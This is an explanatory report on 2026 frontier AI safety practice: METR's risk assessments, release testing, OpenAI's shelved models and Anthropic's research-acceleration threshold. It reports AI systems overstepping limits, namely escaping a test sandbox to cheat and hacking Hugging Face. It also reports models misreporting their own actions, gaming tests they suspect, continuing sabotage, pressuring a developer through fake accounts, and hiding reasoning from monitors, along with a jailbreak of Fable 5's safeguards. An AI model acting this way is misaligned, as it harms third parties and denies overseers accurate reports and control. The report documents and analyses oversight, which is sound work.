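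A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the 2026 version an improvement overall but its governance section thin. It also criticises the company's continued reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability. This reliance is a particular problem when a model is used internally, because outsiders may not know there was anything to review.

### METR's assessment of four companies

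METR tried to provide an outside check that did not depend on releases. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had proposed assessing the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, rather than for one model at a time, and combining the results into public reports on the industry.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies also supplied confidential information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one for the industry. The companies decided which of their confidential information METR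 could publish but had no right to approve the public report.

METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. For means, it used benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks to find out what harm agents could do. For motive, it looked at incidents of agents misbehaving, including some that the companies had privately reported to it, and at the incentives that training created. For opportunity, it examined the safeguards. In a related exercise, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents.

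METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

Assessing a whole company makes sense for this kind of risk, because the danger depends on the safeguards and the agents' access as much as on any one model. Such an assessment can also cover models that one tied to public release would miss. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview eight days after the pilot period began, and Anthropic did not release it to the public.

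The pilot did have serious limits, and METR was open about them:

- Until it approved the use of its confidential information, any company could leave without the public being told.
- Companies could remove or anonymise confidential details. METR disclosed this only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR depended on good relations with the companies. It objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

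The right to leave silently is the most worrying of these, because a company with embarrassing results could have withdrawn, and readers would have seen a more reassuring picture of the industry without knowing why. METR may have had little choice, since it could not force anyone to take part. It still stood by its conclusions, and asked for clearer disclosure rules in future assessments.

METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. At a doubling time of 110 days, frontier models' time horizons would have grown by about half in those nine weeks. An assessment like this can find weaknesses in a company's monitoring, but it doesn't replace a check before each new model goes into use. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. It also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, and it went on to assess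 AI research at Anthropic in October.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two months after METR's report, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were trying to cheat on an internal test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They included GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest public model, and an unreleased model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the unreleased model was mainly responsible and gives the following dates.

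| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices that an agent has reached the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; it later tightens controls and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents have regained internet access |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and gain wider access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly |
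| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI had an early warning about seven weeks before the investigation, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. A company therefore needs clear rules about who must be told of such a warning and who can stop a test, as well as tests that detect the problem.

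OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a check before release could not have prevented the incident. A check before wide staff use would also have come too late, because the models caused the harm while OpenAI was testing them. Testers often run a model without its safeguards, which makes testing one of the riskier ways to use it. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the usual ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. Testers who leave those out need isolation and monitoring that work even when the model misbehaves.

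OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in question. It calculated that its newer system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved that system with knowledge of the incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well the system would handle something unfamiliar.

OpenAI isolated the unreleased model's weights and temporarily stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers. Besides the two-week training pause, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* reported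 that OpenAI had shelved the unreleased model.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation and argued that no company could solve AI safety in secret. OpenAI had outside advisers check its investigation, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out their own inquiry into the models' behaviour.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, and it was still working on a framework for these practices. Under such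 a rule, a company would have to justify running the model while it was still in training, before most of its staff could use it.

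## Testing before public release and deciding to hold a model back

OpenAI's proposal would move the main safety decision about a model to the training stage. For now, companies make many of their firmest safety decisions in the last weeks before release, when the model is nearly finished and has a planned launch date. Staff have often been using the model for some time by then, but test results can still change who else gets it and with which safeguards.

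### From final checkpoint to decision

The company first picks a checkpoint it expects to release. Staff run automated tests on it, then slower tests that need experts, and add the filters and monitors that customers' versions will have. Outside testers examine the same checkpoint or an earlier one. The company's leaders can then release the model to everyone or only to selected users, delay it, or shelve it.

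OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had earlier called Astra, four weeks after concluding on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability. After reaching that conclusion, OpenAI had experts test the model's ability to attack a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control.

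Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Meanwhile, OpenAI worked on the safeguards. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still lets through about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors suspicious accounts. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model went first to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI limited access to the most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers.

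### How long outside testers have

Anthropic's partners got Claude Mythos Preview only six weeks after the company's own staff did, which limits how long outsiders can have tested it before then. METR tested it during part of March, so it had less than a month for a measurement that takes at least one to two weeks. That is enough time for perhaps one repeat, but not for designing harder tasks when a model turns out to be too good for the existing ones. METR did not present its harder set until November.

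Short windows also limit how often testers can repeat a long task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI reported that the model finished three times and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Halving that interval would take roughly four times as many attempts.

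Outsiders may test a different version of a model from the one people end up using. About a month after the launch, AISI tried a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports. The rise from three to six could be luck, since if the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still do at least that much better nearly one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Anyone still relying on the April result in May would have thought the second attack was out of reach.

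METR had also tested an early version, and Anthropic had run its slowest biology tests on one. Testing early versions is hard to avoid if a company keeps improving a model until shortly before launch. For example, if outside testers need two weeks for a measurement and the company needs another week to discuss and act on the result, the final checkpoint has to exist three weeks before release. If training ends only ten days before release, the testers have to use an older version, and the company has to argue that the difference doesn't matter.

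Some differences between the tested model and the ordinary product are deliberate. OpenAI's published hacking results for Astra came from the version for approved security specialists. That version is the right one for measuring what the model can do, but testing the safeguards requires the ordinary product.

Outside testers can also look for bad behaviour, as AISI did with pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. It found no cases of a model sabotaging safety research unprompted. AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage that had already started. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. A company could repeat such a test on its final checkpoint, provided it had the results in time.

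Government testers have gained more access since Mythos Preview. Tech Jack Solutions' *Mythos Made It Mandatory*, citing CNBC, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed pre-release testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), bringing the number of companies with such agreements to five. In June, Anthropic promised government partners earlier access to any model that significantly advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The promise covers the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic will assign technical staff to help the testers. Anthropic did not commit to a minimum number of days for the earlier access.

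### Scores at the top of the scale

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test. OpenAI also worried that the model's training data included the answers, in which case the score might exaggerate its skill.

The company therefore built a replacement test from 20 recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text. During the test, it also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. The replacement worked, but with only 20 flaws, each one counts for five percentage points. A company also can't prepare such a test long in advance, because its value depends on the flaws being new.

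Outside tests have the same problem. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, and by May 2026 it had finished both of AISI's simulated attacks at least once. A test can go from impossible to mostly solved in about a year, so a company that waits until the last weeks before release to check whether a test still works will have little time to replace it.

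### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects that it is being tested. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts. Later models do this more often. In one pre-release test covered in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

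The two percentages come from different tests, so they don't show how fast the habit is growing. Anthropic's audits give a better comparison between models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that investigators examined each model's internal activity, and a judge scored how much the idea of being tested had influenced what the model did. The score was high enough to link that idea to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

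These figures don't show whether suspecting a test made the model behave better or worse. Even constant suspicion does no harm if the model would act the same without it. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of the effect.

One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut and sometimes added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

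A simple formula shows how such an effect could distort a release test. If a model suspects a test in a share a of runs, and misbehaves at rate s when it suspects one and u when it doesn't, the test measures

measured rate = a × s + (1 − a) × u

With peralice's rates for Fable 5.2 (s = 7%, u = 34%), a model that suspected a test in 29% of runs would have a measured rate of 26%, fairly close to the 34% that users would see if it never suspected a test in normal use. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, the measured rate would be 8%, less than a quarter of what users would see. These figures only illustrate the danger, because they combine results from unrelated experiments and because suspecting a test is not the same as being told of one. The true gap could also be larger, because Fable 5.2 may have been suspicious in some of the runs without the added line.

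Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that recognises a test could hide dangerous skills as well as bad behaviour, which would make the test weaker evidence. This mostly affects good results, because a model that behaves perfectly may be safe or may have recognised the test. If a model lies to its testers even when it suspects a test, the company still has a strong reason to hold it back.

AISI and Anthropic have already disagreed about such a case. While AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both organisations found that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed on whether this was because the models were better trained or because they noticed they were being tested.

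The same doubt applies to one of OpenAI's most reassuring results for Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built traps from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's result could mean that it is well behaved or that it recognised the traps. OpenAI released Astra with monitors that can stop the model while it is working, so it did not rely on this result alone.

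The Institute for Security and Technology concludes from Mythos Preview that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main means of control. It would rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, responding to incidents and regularly renewing permission to operate them. This would help with two limits of testing, since real use has no maximum score and a model is less likely to treat it as a test. But monitoring may find a problem only after it has caused some harm.

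### Mythos Preview and the public Fable 5

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a restricted release in April through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Restricted release suits a skill useful for both attack and defence, because defenders can repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

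In June, Anthropic found a way to release a model of this class to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public model, Fable 5, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

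Fable 5's classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, and Anthropic also has them block requests that are probably harmless. This creates a safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger than in any earlier launch, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only harmless or ambiguous material. As a result, the model also refuses ordinary programming and security work from legitimate users.

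Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the US government intervened.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
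| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, which is unusual for a measure aimed at a released model. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its customers' nationality, so it cut off all of them. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

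The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin.

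Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, and the comparison supports Anthropic's view that this one was minor. It can't rule out that someone would find a more serious one, and the account of the dispute comes from Anthropic, whose product was off the market. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and also found them extremely strong.

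To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The export controls lasted 18 days, so Anthropic spent at most that long improving an existing safeguard, compared with at least seven months on its first ASL-3 protections.

A company and a government can avoid some of this disruption by agreeing before release on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has started drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is correct.

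Governments were also influencing other releases by then. On 26 June, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with customers approved one at a time.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model was due in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in October, and could do more complex tasks with less help.

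Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two alignment evaluations. One tested whether the model keeps to what the user has authorised. It continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. The other tested whether the model is honest about its own actions, and it sometimes reported them wrongly.

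*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that greater persistence had made the delayed model more useful but also more likely to exceed its instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model so far. Developers therefore need to test each new version, even when the previous one did well and the version number hardly changes.

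The case is good evidence that release tests can stop a product. OpenAI gave up a launch shortly before its developer conference, where it has often announced new products. Even if the model could tell it was being tested, that does little to weaken the case for holding it back, because it misbehaved anyway.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Releasing it needed stronger evidence than shelving GPT-6.1 did. If a successor does better on the same two evaluations, the company may have fixed the behaviour, or the new model may be better at recognising the evaluations. New test scenarios and monitoring the model in use can help distinguish these explanations.

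It matters whether OpenAI applied the same standard to its own staff's use of the model. Jain stressed that development should be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or in a product for users. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. If that evaluation is as strict as the one for release, a model like GPT-6.1 Astra should fail both. If it is easier, a model can pass it but fail the release evaluation, leaving the model available only to OpenAI's staff.

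On 18 November, OpenAI published its wider requirements for research, internal use and external release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains its models in environments without internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, the company can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These controls reduce the danger while a model is still inside the company, but they don't let outsiders test it.

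### Keeping the strongest models inside

In November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release future frontier models at all. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people who knew of the discussions. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some wanted to reserve such models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

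Sources told Axios that the most advanced internal models were hiding their reasoning from the people monitoring them or writing a misleading version of it. If so, the tests these models would have to pass before release are becoming less reliable just as the companies make them stricter. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

The sources are anonymous, and people who are worried may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But there is public evidence that the companies have stronger models than the ones they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

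An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic's reply fits the events of 2026 better than the idea that an unreleased model is safe. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Holding a model back prevents the public from misusing it, but the dangers of theft and internal use remain.

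A stricter release test also widens the gap between internal and public models if staff keep using new models as before. Suppose staff get a model as soon as it is ready and the public gets it six weeks later. The company then adds a test, and fixing the problems it finds takes another eight weeks. The last column shows how much the best internal model's time horizon would grow during the gap if it kept doubling every 110 days.

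| Where the new test applies | Staff start | Public release | Gap | Growth in horizon during the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new test | Week 0 | Week 6 | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Release only | Week 0 | Week 14 | 14 weeks | 1.9 times |
| Internal use and release | Week 8 | Week 14 | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |

The public gets the model on the same day in both of the last two rows. If the test applies only to release, staff have eight more weeks to use the model to build the next one, which could widen the gap.

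One failed test may make little difference. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra within about a month of the planned launch, and at this rate the horizon grows by only about a fifth in a month. The gap becomes large if several models in a row fail and staff keep using each one.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August came closer to the last row. It delayed the release and also paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had put a large reinforcement learning run on hold and did not restart it until 28 August, so it gave up some research as well as some sales.

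Axios describes a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and outsiders get some of the benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. But independent researchers would then have less chance to find the models' weaknesses, the way Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 within days of its release.

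## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

A company that doesn't release its strongest model can still use it to build the next one. Anthropic has a capability threshold for this, which is met when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. In its February 2026 risk report, the company rated the risk from automated research as very low. In November it told investors that it had met the threshold. METR examined the company's evidence twice between these statements, so outsiders can follow this judgment more closely than most.

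### What counts as dramatic acceleration

The July 2026 policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to that. The other way is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities.
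- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", so that more of the same would probably speed progress up further.

According to a footnote, the doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one. The company has to compare the new pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has kept up without such help over at least three model generations. Faster progress from hiring or buying more chips doesn't count.

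The first condition sets a number, while the second requires only plausibility, so Anthropic could meet the threshold without being sure that AI was the cause. Anthropic clarified the definition in April after readers pointed out that the original wording was unclear.

METR fairly calls this an early warning threshold. Faster research does no harm by itself, but the models it produces could have any of the other dangerous abilities before safeguards are ready.

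### The February report and its staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence behind this argument: Anthropic's own tests of AI research skills, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

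In May, METR found that this evidence did not support the conclusion. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic problem was that the argument focused on full automation and left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported this conclusion, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. But this evidence appeared only after the model's release, so Anthropic could not have used it in February to decide whether the model was safe to release. METR wrote that, based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. It recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers, and more indicators that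 change early.

METR had good reason to distrust surveys. In its early-2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. In a later update, METR (2026) thought programmers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026, but could not measure how much more. It had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

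Survey answers also depend on the question asked. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. People can finish many more tasks without producing much more value if they would not have bothered with the extra tasks before.

The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview has the same weakness. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, such a figure would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI tools and having no AI but a staff that did four hours of work in every hour, including hours spent in meetings. According to the post, a gain that large is very unlikely.

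### The August report, just below two

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. The company disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security readers, found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests and it therefore had to rely more on trends.

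According to the public version, AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production software.

Anthropic had been less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

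That criticism is fair. "Less than two" is accurate but suggests a comfortable margin. If the old pace was 15.5 points a year on the AECI, the difference between 1.97 and 2 times that pace is less than half a point a year, which is too small to measure.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. The two groups therefore disagreed more about how to describe a result so close to the threshold than about the facts.

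Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not. METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of a larger assessment and published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about nine points in that time, more than the jump to Mythos Preview.

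### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The larger assessment appeared on the same day. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR conducted its assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Some of the scores were for unreleased models. METR neither requested nor received access to those models, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements.

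METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

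The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, it got the much wider range in the second row, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing its models with theirs could hide some of its progress. The explanations have opposite implications for the threshold, and the public data are not enough to tell which is right.

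The choice of baseline is another difficulty. METR used the average pace over nineteen months, but the policy also refers to the fastest sustained pace. If that pace was 10% above the average, the same scores would give a speed-up of 1.7 instead of 1.9. However, AI may already have been helping Anthropic's researchers in 2025, and removing that help from the baseline would make the speed-up larger.

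METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress in the main analysis, it adds 0.72 to a baseline of 1, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is less than a doubling, but the second condition requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the speed-up.

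The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Any speed-up from hiring would not count towards the threshold. METR gave little weight to informal polls on the company's chat system, in which staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work by a factor of about 12 on average.

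Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. The first condition refers to AI capabilities as a whole, so someone who doubts that scores on these tasks reflect general ability has a reason to doubt that the condition is met.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say where it had relied on redacted material, and it listed the important items it could and could not discuss.

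Those items included forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI and, as Mowshowitz points out, the analysis of bottlenecks. The public can therefore examine part of the evidence for the first condition, but has to take METR's word for most of the second.

Mowshowitz thinks the published argument is only the part that METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. METR did see the hidden evidence and still reached a conclusion close to the published number. But it also wrote that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. An outsider who saw all the evidence might well have settled on a somewhat different figure.

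Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could help other labs go faster. That concern is reasonable for training methods, but it is less obvious why it should apply to all evidence about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

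### Cotra's argument that the threshold was already crossed

The day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She argued that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, that AI was probably the main reason, and that the policy requires nothing more for the threshold to be crossed.

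Cotra then worked backwards to how much faster the researchers must be working. She treats effective compute as training compute multiplied by algorithmic improvements, and AI mostly speeds up the algorithmic improvements. In the example from Anthropic's policy, each grows threefold in an ordinary year, for a 9-fold gain in total. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two ordinary years into one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If training compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times faster, and uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

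Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so doubling their speed does not double the rate of discovery. Cotra uses a simple model from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

If AI increases only labour, speeding up algorithmic progress by 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work. Ten times the labour here means that every researcher works ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since they would have to coordinate.

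If training compute and algorithms contributed equally to the old pace, and AI raises the overall pace by a factor of s, algorithms have to improve 2s − 1 times as fast, and researchers have to work (2s − 1)² times as fast. Because of the squaring, the required increase in research speed is very sensitive to s. The table applies this calculation to METR's estimates, without Cotra's adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find.

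| Overall speed-up due to AI | Algorithmic progress | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|
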